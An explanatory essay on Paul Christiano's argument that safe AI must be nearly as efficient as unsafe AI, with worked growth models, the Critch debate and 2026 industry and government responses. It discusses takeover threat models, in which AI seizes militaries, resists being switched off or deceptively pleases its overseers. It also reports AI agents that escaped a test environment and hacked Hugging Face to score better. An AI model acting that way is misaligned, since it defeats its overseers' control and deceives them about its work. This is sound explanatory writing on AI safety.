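# Paul Christiano's "Technical and social approaches to AI safety"

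## The essay and Christiano's early writing on AI strategy

*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* is a short essay by the American researcher Paul Christiano on how people might keep control of a world in which machines do most of the work. Christiano worries that engineers may learn to build very capable artificial intelligence (AI) before they learn to build AI that does what its users want, and that AI that doesn't do what they want may also be cheaper and more effective. He divides the remedies into technical ones, which give people AI that is both safe and competitive, and social ones, which get people not to use unsafe AI. He thinks any solution needs progress on both, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

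He uses this to set a research target. He thinks society has a good chance of coping if safe AI is 10% worse than unsafe AI, and a poor one if it is ten times worse. Most of the value therefore lies in making safe AI nearly as good as unsafe AI, and he considers 90% as good to be close enough. A safe method that is far less competitive gains little. Insisting on a perfect method means working to close a small gap that regulation and ordinary professional ethics might handle anyway. The essay matters mainly because it explains why so much of Christiano's other work requires safe AI to be nearly as competitive as unsafe AI.

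Christiano wrote the essay as a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, while he kept a blog on what he called "AI control". In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described its contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the blog with a grant. After his doctorate in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. He became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September.

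The usual date for the essay is 2016, but the evidence for it is weak. The copy on Arbital, a now-defunct site for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, is undated. Christiano last edited the blog's index page on 2 February 2016, but the essay is not among the 41 posts listed there. Even a date on Arbital would not show when the essay first appeared, because the site held copies of posts already published elsewhere, mostly on the blogging platform Medium. For example, the Arbital index includes the post on approval-directed agents and *Scalable AI control*, which the bibliography of the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) dates to 2014 and 2015 respectively. The essay uses the word "control", which Christiano was giving up by the end of 2016, so it was probably written no later than about then. An original from 2015 would fit everything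 known about the essay, so 2016 is best taken as approximate.

### What the terms mean

Christiano used "the AI control problem" to mean the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want. He called it the "big-picture problem" in *The steering problem*, an early forum post. Most researchers now say "alignment", and Christiano eventually adopted that word too. He published *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* on 19 November 2016, and *my recent posts*, his roundup from the time, lists the post now known as "Prosaic AI alignment" as "Prosaic AI control". In an undated call for funding proposals, *AI alignment topics*, he defined alignment as building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests".

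"AI control" has since acquired a narrower sense, which the dialogue *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* contrasts with alignment. Alignment work tries to keep AI systems from having goals that conflict with human values. Control work assumes that a system may have such goals and tries to make sure that it could not get past the safeguards if it did. Christiano's essay is about the older, broader problem, so a reader who assumes the newer meaning will mistake it for an essay on containment.

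Christiano considers an AI system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want and they keep effective control over most of any money or influence it gains. He measures safety by the expected fraction of the system's output that the user captures. Because this is an expected value, it also accommodates the view of many futurists that a system will turn out either almost wholly safe or almost wholly unsafe. A system with even odds of each has a safety of about one half. The definition leaves out much of what people now discuss as AI safety. For example, a system that faithfully helps a criminal is perfectly safe by this standard, because its user has lost nothing.

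An efficient system is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other that people could build with existing technology. The comparison is with the best available machine, not with a human worker, and the standard becomes harder to meet over time. As AI becomes cheaper relative to labour, each hour of human checking makes up a larger share of the total cost, so in the long run an efficient system can use hardly any human labour. The most obvious safety measure, having a person approve each step, therefore becomes less affordable as the machines improve.

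Christiano uses "efficiency" inconsistently. He defines it as a system's cost divided by the cost of the most efficient system that can do the same task, so the best possible score is 1 and higher numbers are worse. But the figures in his recommendations, such as 90%, 10% and 1%, are the inverse, the cheapest system's cost divided by the cost of the system in question. A system with 90% efficiency costs about 1.11 times as much as the cheapest, one with 10% efficiency costs ten times as much, and one with 0.001% efficiency, the lowest figure he mentions, costs a hundred thousand times as much. His "10x gap" therefore means 10% efficiency, while his "10% gap" means roughly 90% efficiency. The inconsistency doesn't invalidate his argument, but a reader who confuses a 10% gap with 10% efficiency will get the conclusion backwards.

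The two measures combine in a simple model. Output rises in proportion to efficiency, and the user and whatever other goals the system pursues split that output between them. If *e* is efficiency as a percentage of the best and *s* is safety, the user receives

*e* × *s*

of what the most efficient system could produce. Suppose the only safe system on offer has 10% efficiency and its unsafe rival has full efficiency but a safety of one half. The safe system yields its user 0.1 and the unsafe one yields 0.5. A user who looks only at the returns will choose the unsafe system and accept that an equal share goes to ends nobody chose. Raise the safe system to 90% and the same selfish user switches sides. Christiano lists other reasons why somebody might choose an unsafe system, among them sharing its values or trading with someone who does, but self-interest is enough to create the problem.

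He compares the arrangement to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer gets more out of an employee by giving them a larger share of the gains. He warns against relying heavily on either the comparison or the model. The comparison came up again on the podcast AXRP in 2021, when the host asked how unaligned AI could be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano replied that the metaphor was "not that bad", provided one imagined ten bad employees for every human being.

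A technical solution is a way of building safe AI, and the less efficiency it sacrifices, the better it is. If a technical solution were perfect, it would hardly matter how badly society coordinated. A social solution is any arrangement that keeps unsafe AI from being used or from gaining influence, a category Christiano admits is very broad. It includes researchers preferring to develop and share safe systems, and governments restricting unsafe systems or confiscating the resources they have gathered. Less obviously, it includes a single safety-conscious project being so far ahead of its rivals that it can use safe but inefficient AI. This counts as social because it depends on who has the technology and doesn't improve the technology itself. Christiano is sceptical of most of these arrangements, especially the draconian ones that a very large efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI would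 require.

### The posts around it

The demand for safety without much loss of efficiency runs through Christiano's writing from about 2014 to 2017. It already appears in *The Steering Problem*, a 2014 document that he later abridged. He supposes that engineers have reproduced human-level mental abilities and can use them as black boxes, without seeing how they work. He then asks whether anyone could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. He includes efficiency in his definition of "useful", which compares the program with an imagined human called Hugh. The program is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if people could convert every project that relies on Hugh into one that relies on the program, without needing much more time, computing power or human labour, and without significant new side effects. For abilities beyond the human level, he asks for systems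 that work towards their owner's interests and are "nearly as effective" as the best goal-directed systems that the same abilities allow.

Christiano's reason for caring about the steering problem is an early version of the essay's. Some goals, such as growth, are easy to state exactly, while others, such as running a good academic conference, are not. Given a black box with human-level abilities, engineers could probably build an autonomous corporation that maximised its own growth. If the box were cheaper than human staff, such corporations could displace conventional ones and then pay people to protect them or campaign for favourable laws. The danger is that machines could pursue simple goals more efficiently than human ones. Christiano's progress report, *The state of the steering problem*, describes the problem in terms close to the essay's, as how to engineer a system that is both efficient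 and aligned with human interests. He thought he had a reasonable candidate solution for the case where the black box answers precise questions as well as a human, though it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations.

The posts on approval-directed agents, which begin in 2014, propose an agent with no goal of its own. At each step it takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over. This design requires the overseer's judgement to enter into every choice, and cost is less prominent than in the other posts. In *Scalable AI control* Christiano asks for methods that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He would not accept a technique that needs continuous invention to keep pace. This requirement is also partly about cost, since somebody has to pay for the invention.

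Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which does not address what happens when a competitor skips safety precautions, the question from which his essay starts. The paper discusses accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and lists five practical research problems. A machine may damage its surroundings while doing its task, or collect its reward without doing what its designers intended. It may have to learn from a human who can check only a little of its work, experiment in dangerous ways, or misbehave in conditions unlike those of its training. The paper does consider cost, because human checking is expensive, but only the cost a designer faces in training a single system.

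He returned to it in November 2016 in his post on "prosaic" AI, where he argues that research should first consider the case where AI involves no "unknown unknowns", meaning that engineers reach human-level AI by extending existing methods and learn nothing new about intelligence. If they did so without knowing how to align such systems, everyone might agree to run only handicapped ones. Any party could then gain an economic advantage by cheating, and a few cheats might soon overtake an honest majority. That same month, in *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) conceded that solving AI control only delays the day when humanity needs global coordination, because other destructive technologies will require it too. He still considered the work high-impact.

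*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* states the demand most fully. Christiano wants solutions that are secure, meaning that they hold up even when an adversary shapes the environment, and scalable in the sense of the earlier post. He also wants them to be competitive, imposing minimal overhead compared with AI built without regard for its users. He notes that it is easy to avoid unsafe AI by building something else, such as a spreadsheet, so what matters is how much one has to sacrifice. Part of his case for competitiveness repeats the essay's reasoning. Nobody can adopt an uncompetitive method alone, since a country that handicapped its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one, and the greater the overhead of alignment, the harder the coordination problem society has to solve.

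Yet Christiano sets a stricter standard here than in the essay, where he saw no need to focus on reaching 100% efficiency. He now counts a method as a success if the fraction of resources that goes to alignment shrinks towards zero as systems grow more powerful, which amounts to an efficiency that approaches 100%. His reason, which the essay doesn't give, is that researchers can easily see that a method is uncompetitive, for example because it forbids some useful technique, but will find it very hard to tell in advance by how much. Someone who aims for 90% efficiency may end up with 10%. By Christiano's own estimate, society has a good chance of handling the gap at 90% but probably cannot handle the gap at 10%.

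## What a cost gap between safe and unsafe AI does

Whether safe AI reaches 90% efficiency or only 10% affects both which system a self-interested user will choose and how quickly unsafe systems gain resources relative to everyone else. Christiano's linear model covers the user's choice. Large gaps alarm him mostly because the gain in resources compounds.

### The user's choice

In that model, a user who cares only about the return will choose a fully efficient but unsafe system whenever its safety is higher than the safe system's efficiency.

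Christiano doesn't work through an example, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the most efficient system could produce 100 units, and a safe system with 90% efficiency gives the user 90. A selfish user would choose an unsafe system that gives them 95, even though it diverts the other 5 to ends that nobody picked, but would reject one that diverts more than 10. If the safe system had only 10% efficiency, the same user would accept an unsafe system that diverts almost 90. So a small gap doesn't guarantee that people will choose safe AI, but it does limit how bad a system they will accept.

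The Arbital copy of the essay gives two reasons besides self-interest for choosing an unsafe system. Some users may share the system's values, or may value the spread of intelligence or complexity for its own sake. They don't regard the output it diverts as a loss, so they compare its full output of 100 with the safe system's 90, and even a slight gap is enough for them to choose the unsafe system. If the gap vanished, they would have no reason to prefer it, since they could direct a safe system to the same ends. Other users may be trading with somebody who shares the system's values and will subsidise its use. If an unsafe system passes on 80% of its output to the user, a subsidy of 11 units makes it more attractive than a safe system at 90% efficiency. If the safe system were only 10% efficient, the backer would not need to pay anything.

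In Christiano's analogy of an employer with an imperfectly loyal agent, the employer can also get more done by adopting values closer to the agent's. The economist Robin Hanson later used the same analogy to argue against Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's account of how AI might slip out of human control. Hanson points out that economists have studied disloyal agents at length and usually find that the losses are modest. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, so greater intelligence alone shouldn't increase the losses. He thinks losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work, and he doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers.

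Hanson's proportional losses closely resemble the linear model with safety held constant, and they conflict with Christiano's worry less than Hanson supposed. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson raised Hanson's objection with Christiano while writing *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. He answered that disloyal AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, unless a conflict followed, but that they would lose their share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms if there is no conflict. Carlier and Davidson also found little in the economic literature about how large the losses would be. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the agent, and most of the models assume that somebody can enforce the contract.

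### How the gap compounds

In the essay Christiano claims that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would increase the proportional influence of unsafe AI by 30 to 1,000 times per decade. He gives a range because the tenfold advantage could apply either to average economic growth or to the higher returns that investors earn on capital. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Call the ordinary yearly growth rate *r* and the advantage *k*, so that resources invested safely grow at *r* and those invested unsafely at *k* × *r*. Relative influence is the resources under unsafe AI divided by those under human control. With continuous compounding, ten years multiply it by

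exp((*k* − 1) × *r* × 10).

For *k* = 10, a growth rate of 3.8% gives about 30, and 7.7% gives about 1,000. The lower rate is close to the world economy's growth of about 4% a year in the mid-twentieth century, and the higher rate is a plausible return on investment. Annual compounding gives only about 17 and 144, so Christiano presumably had continuous compounding in mind. At 90% efficiency, the advantage is only 1.11, and the same formula gives 1.04 to 1.09.

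The table applies these multipliers to unsafe systems that start with 0.1% of all resources.

| Efficiency of safe AI | Ordinary growth per year | Multiplier per decade | Unsafe share after ten years | Years until unsafe share reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | about 30 | 3% | 20 |
| 10% | 7.7% | about 1,000 | 51% | 10 |
| 90% | 3.8% | 1.04 | 0.104% | about 1,640 |
| 90% | 7.7% | 1.09 | 0.109% | about 810 |

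If unsafe systems have a tenfold advantage and a government overlooks one part in a thousand of all investment, those systems will hold as much as everyone else combined within ten or twenty years. With the smaller advantage, this takes centuries, and someone might well find a better safe method in that time. The table also shows that human wealth can rise while human influence falls. In the first row, people become slightly more than twice as rich over twenty years, but their share of the world's resources falls from nearly all to half.

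If AI also speeds up the whole economy, it is better to measure time in doublings of the resources that people hold safely than in calendar years. Each doubling multiplies the relative influence of unsafe systems by 2 to the power *k* − 1, which is 512 for the tenfold advantage and 1.08 for the small one, whatever the growth rate. Unsafe systems go from 0.1% to half in about 1.1 doublings with the tenfold advantage and about 90 with the small one. These take 22 and 1,800 years respectively if safe resources double every 20 years, or 13 months and 90 years if they double every year. Christiano told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that he expected only one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. A tenfold advantage would then leave legislators hardly any time, unless they also used AI to speed up their own work.

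These figures concern resources that have left human control altogether. A selfish user is more likely to choose something milder, such as the system that passes on 95%. One can extend Christiano's model to this case by assuming that everybody uses such a system and that the diverted 5% of each year's gains keeps growing at the ordinary rate outside human control. Each user is richer for having chosen 95% over 90%, but the human share of all resources halves with every 20 doublings of the economy, or about every 365 years at 3.8% growth. If the systems pass on only 20%, it halves every 1.25 doublings, or about every 23 years.

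### Whether a cheaper system keeps growing faster

Christiano moves quickly from a gap in the cost of AI to a gap in growth, but the two need not be the same size. One reason is that firms pay for more than AI. If a firm that spends a fifth of its budget on unsafe AI switches to safe AI that costs ten times as much, its total costs rise from 100 to 280, a serious handicap but well short of tenfold. If the safe AI is 90% as efficient, they rise to about 102. The handicap approaches the full gap only as AI takes over most of the work, so the essay's figures fit a heavily automated economy better than today's.

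Growth also needs land, energy and factories. Investors who could expand by 38% a year, ten times the ordinary 3.8%, would bid up the price of all three, and competition would force them to pass much of their cost savings on to customers. Christiano accepted a version of this point when he told Filan that doubling the number of AI workers wouldn't double output, because of bottlenecks. If bottlenecks cut the growth advantage from tenfold to twofold, unsafe systems' relative influence grows by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.2 per decade, and they take 90 to 180 years to go from 0.1% of total influence to half.

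The advantage must also last. If researchers close a tenfold gap after two years, relative influence will have grown two- to fourfold and will then stop growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several recent accounts of gradual human decline for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Christiano's figure for a decade has the same weakness, since it leaves out recessions, wars and computer chip shortages.

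So the range of 30 to 1,000 is best read as the result without bottlenecks or interruptions. The result for small gaps is more secure, because bottlenecks and interruptions would only shrink an advantage that is already small.

### Investment and force

The growth calculation also assumes that unsafe AI gains influence the way an investor does, by earning returns and reinvesting them. A system could instead steal, threaten or fight. Christiano discussed this problem more generally in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (16 September 2019). The name comes from a game theory argument about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

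For AI, the assumption is that people with loyal AI can copy any method disloyal AI might use to gain lasting influence, and can do about as well with it per unit of resources. People who start with 99% of the resources should then expect to keep roughly 99% of the influence, in markets or elsewhere. An efficiency gap breaks the assumption because people with loyal AI would need more resources to get the same result. This is one more reason to want safe AI to be competitive.

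The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that the assumption would hold even for competitive systems. People make mistakes about what they want, and an AI that defers to its user has to respect some of them, while a disloyal system does not. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that a good assistant would not take orders such as "start a car company" at face value. Its task would be to acquire flexible influence that the user controls. He conceded that disloyal AI might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do, and that people might hand resources to a disloyal system because doing so seemed a good idea at the time. A one-time advantage is less serious than an efficiency gap because the gain in relative influence doesn't compound.

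Force is harder to fit into the scheme, because people have bodies that they must keep alive and a machine may have no equivalent weakness. Force could also matter long before unsafe systems own half of everything. Christiano told Filan that, unless people were very careful, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered. People who then tried to switch the systems off might find that the systems had already seized what was needed to hand the work to anyone else. The time it takes unsafe AI to acquire half of everything is therefore an upper limit on the time people have to respond. Governments can also use force, and one that confiscates the resources of unsafe AI early can stop the compounding.

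### Failures among well-behaved systems

Christiano writes that efficient, safe AI would remove the most serious dangers "regardless of how well or poorly society coordinates". The mathematician Andrew Critch challenged this kind of claim on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes several ways humanity might die out without any single system or person causing it.

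In his main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that firms automate most of their management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms trade fastest with one another and eventually form a self-sufficient "production web". Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

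Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace with the machines. Both versions end the same way as the first. He concludes that the cause is competitive pressure to produce, which persists no matter which firm or machine carries out each step. Aligning or shutting down a particular system may therefore not help, and changing the rules under which all of them compete may be easier.

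Christiano replied that the firms in the story must already be misaligned. A loyal automated firm would also trade quickly and produce as much as it could, but would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories, and its automated chief executive would warn the board. He asked at what point the aim of benefiting the shareholders would disappear if every machine involved shared it.

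Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees. In his scenario, a board at first meets often with its automated chief executive, which keeps the machine close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to carry on without them. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small lapses add up, and Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano considered such a machine plainly misaligned. He thought alignment research should prevent exactly this kind of machine, which satisfies the board from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

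Much of this dispute depends on how to count the time humans spend supervising AI. By the essay's definitions, an AI chief executive that stays loyal only under slow human supervision is safe but inefficient with that supervision, and efficient but unsafe without it. Critch's boards never had AI that was both safe and efficient, so the story doesn't refute Christiano's claim. It does show how hard the claim's conditions are to meet, because such an AI would have to stay loyal at full speed for years with almost nobody checking.

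Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much competitive pressure matters once aligning AI adds little expense. Christiano thought that looking after people costs so little that those who neglected it would gain on the rest extremely slowly. As an example, he estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would see their share of the economy fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch feared that those who neglected it would gain much faster in the early years, because firms and countries that wanted influence would copy their methods. He put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%.

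Christiano's argument about firms is stronger than Critch's, because Critch never fully explains why a loyal machine would let its owners suffocate. Christiano's argument is weaker on war, as another of Critch's stories shows. Two countries each set up a system to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have, and one system malfunctions. This could happen even if both systems were loyal. Christiano agreed that loyal AI isn't automatically good at bargaining, and he had already written in 2016 that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination. His claim therefore holds at most for the danger that machines take resources away from their users, and not for the harm users do to one another.

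It also doesn't extend to people who own no AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need human labour. For example, a government has much less reason to listen to its citizens if its taxes come from AI profits rather than from their work. If machines replace workers, most people could lose their wages and political leverage even though every system does exactly what its owner asks. Christiano's measure of safety would show no loss here, because it counts only what users capture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that such a loss is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of reversing it, which a falling share of resources doesn't prove.

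*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. These teams could outcompete people working without AI because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI may own, but they expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't.

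## How large a gap society can handle

Christiano offers no data for his judgement that society can probably handle a 10% gap between safe and unsafe AI but not a tenfold one. He also doesn't say what he expects in between, for example if safe AI costs twice as much as unsafe AI. When he wrote, nobody had built AI dangerous enough to test his judgement. The events of 2026 give some indirect evidence, because companies and governments have argued mostly about how fast to develop AI, and much less about whether to use a safe system when an unsafe one is cheaper.

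The two questions are related, because a developer that holds back a new model for safety reasons has to keep using the old one. If the cost of a given task with the best AI halves every *h* months, a developer that is *t* months behind pays 2 to the power *t*/*h* times as much as the leader. The halving times in this table are only illustrative.

| Time behind the leader | Cost relative to the leader if costs halve every year | Cost relative to the leader if costs halve every three months |
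|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 6 weeks | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 90 days | 1.19 | 1.98 |
| 1 year | 2 | 16 |

A developer has to fall more than three years behind for the gap to reach tenfold at the slower rate, but only ten months behind at the faster rate. At the faster rate, a two-week delay produces the 10% gap that Christiano thinks society can probably handle. The same delay is therefore harder to accept when progress is faster.

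### Researchers and their employers

Christiano expects informal coordination among researchers to handle small gaps. He thinks engineers will be happier working on projects they believe contribute to human welfare, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. As a result, he expects safe methods to be somewhat better and easier to apply than they otherwise would be. For large gaps, he "could see things going either way".

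Dario Amodei, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and runs the AI developer Anthropic, relies on the same preference. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and the claim makes his own company look good. The preference also has little effect if researchers see no safe project to join. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

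The broadest agreement among researchers came on 28 July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier*. In this statement, employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on the test. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, put the number of signatories at about 1,337 in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

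The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They also wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. So the people Christiano expected to coordinate informally were asking a government to help them do it. But one signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

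The first steps that followed required little sacrifice from AI companies. On 12 September, Amodei set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check their safety work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Later that month, six AI companies and the US president signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'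 Safety Accord* (2026). Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Outside evaluators and audits make it easier to check a future promise to slow down, but they don't require a company to give up a system that its rivals can use.

On 30 November, Anthropic accepted a disadvantage that is easier to measure. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026). By the table's figures, the 14-day wait would create a gap of 3% to 11% if it covered everything Anthropic does with the model. It covers only one kind of research, so the actual gap is probably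 smaller. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which doesn't suggest that investors expected much harm to the company. Amodei wants the law to make all the leading developers wait 60 to 90 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that level by only 84 days.

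OpenAI has also accepted some setbacks. It paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and it was pausing a second time after its agents escaped again in September, according to another report's headline carried in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). It also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These decisions show that a company can stop for a while without its rivals' agreement. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a major advance, about six weeks after it disclosed the break-in, so the first pause can't have held it back much. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores also accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Companies have so far accepted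 disadvantages about as large as Christiano thought informal coordination could cover, and none has shown that it would accept a large one for long.

### Governments

Christiano would be surprised if international agreement could stop people from adopting unsafe AI that was many times more efficient than safe AI. He compares the problem to nuclear disarmament. If unsafe AI is only modestly more efficient, he thinks that the "most efficient jurisdictions" can deal with it on their own, and that regulation only has to make things very slightly harder for unsafe projects.

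He doesn't explain why, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose a firm using unsafe AI can produce 100 units in the country with the best engineers, power supply and computer chips, and 85 units in the next best country. If the first country bans unsafe AI and safe AI is 90% as efficient, the firm can produce 90 units by staying or 85 by leaving. It will stay, so the ban works even if the second country does nothing. If safe AI is only 10% as efficient, the firm can produce 10 units by staying or 85 by leaving, so the ban works only if every country where the firm could produce more than 10 units joins it. The fine needed to enforce the ban also depends on how efficient safe AI is. An expected fine of 11 units deters a selfish firm from using unsafe AI in the first case, but in the second the fine has to exceed 90.

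The example works only if the first country's advantage is larger than the efficiency gap. If two countries are equally productive, both have to act even when the gap is small. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection about China in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Yet the US government had already held back its leading companies that summer. It suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. Both companies lost time when they could have been selling a finished product, so these actions are better evidence of costly restraint than any of the public statements. They also support Christiano's view that a leading jurisdiction can impose a small cost by itself. But the delays lasted only weeks, and the government acted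 with few published rules, so they are weak evidence of whether it would impose a larger cost for years.

Voluntary agreements between companies have run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down, and they cite the employees' statement from July as an earlier sign of coordination. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google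 made illegal agreement*, that the plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals that would make their subscriptions worth less, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. In Christiano's terms, they are suing over the efficiency that customers would lose.

These are only allegations, but the suit exposes a difficulty that Christiano doesn't discuss. An engineer is free to turn down a job at an unsafe project, but rival companies that agree to hold back may be breaking the law. Washington doesn't seem eager to help. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give the companies an exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The European Union can't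 grant a waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

US president Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He was less hostile in early November, when Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The November remarks are consistent with accepting rules that impose a small burden but not a large one. This is roughly what one would expect from Christiano's argument, but Trump has changed his tone so often that his remarks are weak evidence for it.

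Amodei's proposals for international agreement follow similar reasoning. He thinks the United States and its adversaries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. This is more hopeful than Christiano's comparison to disarmament, because a cap lets each side keep its deterrent. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up little strategic advantage. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful, but it doesn't require either country to give anything up.

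### A developer with a long lead

Christiano's remaining social solution is a single safety-conscious project with a long lead, which needs no agreement between rivals. The project would have to stay ahead either indefinitely or until people can build AI that is both safe and efficient. Christiano adds in a postscript that if AI went from being of little interest to "radically superhuman" within days or weeks, the first developer might take over the world before anybody else caught up. It might then not matter if safety made its AI ten times less efficient and the takeover took ten weeks instead of one, unless "the competition is right on their tails".

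The length of lead it would need is easy to calculate. Let *T* be the time that a developer with fully efficient, unsafe AI would take to reach a decisive position, and let *e* be the efficiency of safe AI, this time as a fraction. The careful leader needs *T*/*e*. A careless rival that starts later by a lead of *L* gets there at *L* + *T*. The leader wins if

*L* > *T* × (1/*e* − 1).

With Christiano's figures of one week and 10% efficiency, the leader needs a head start of more than nine weeks. If the process takes a year instead, the leader needs more than nine years. At 90% efficiency, the leader needs only about 19 hours for the one-week process and 41 days for the one-year process.

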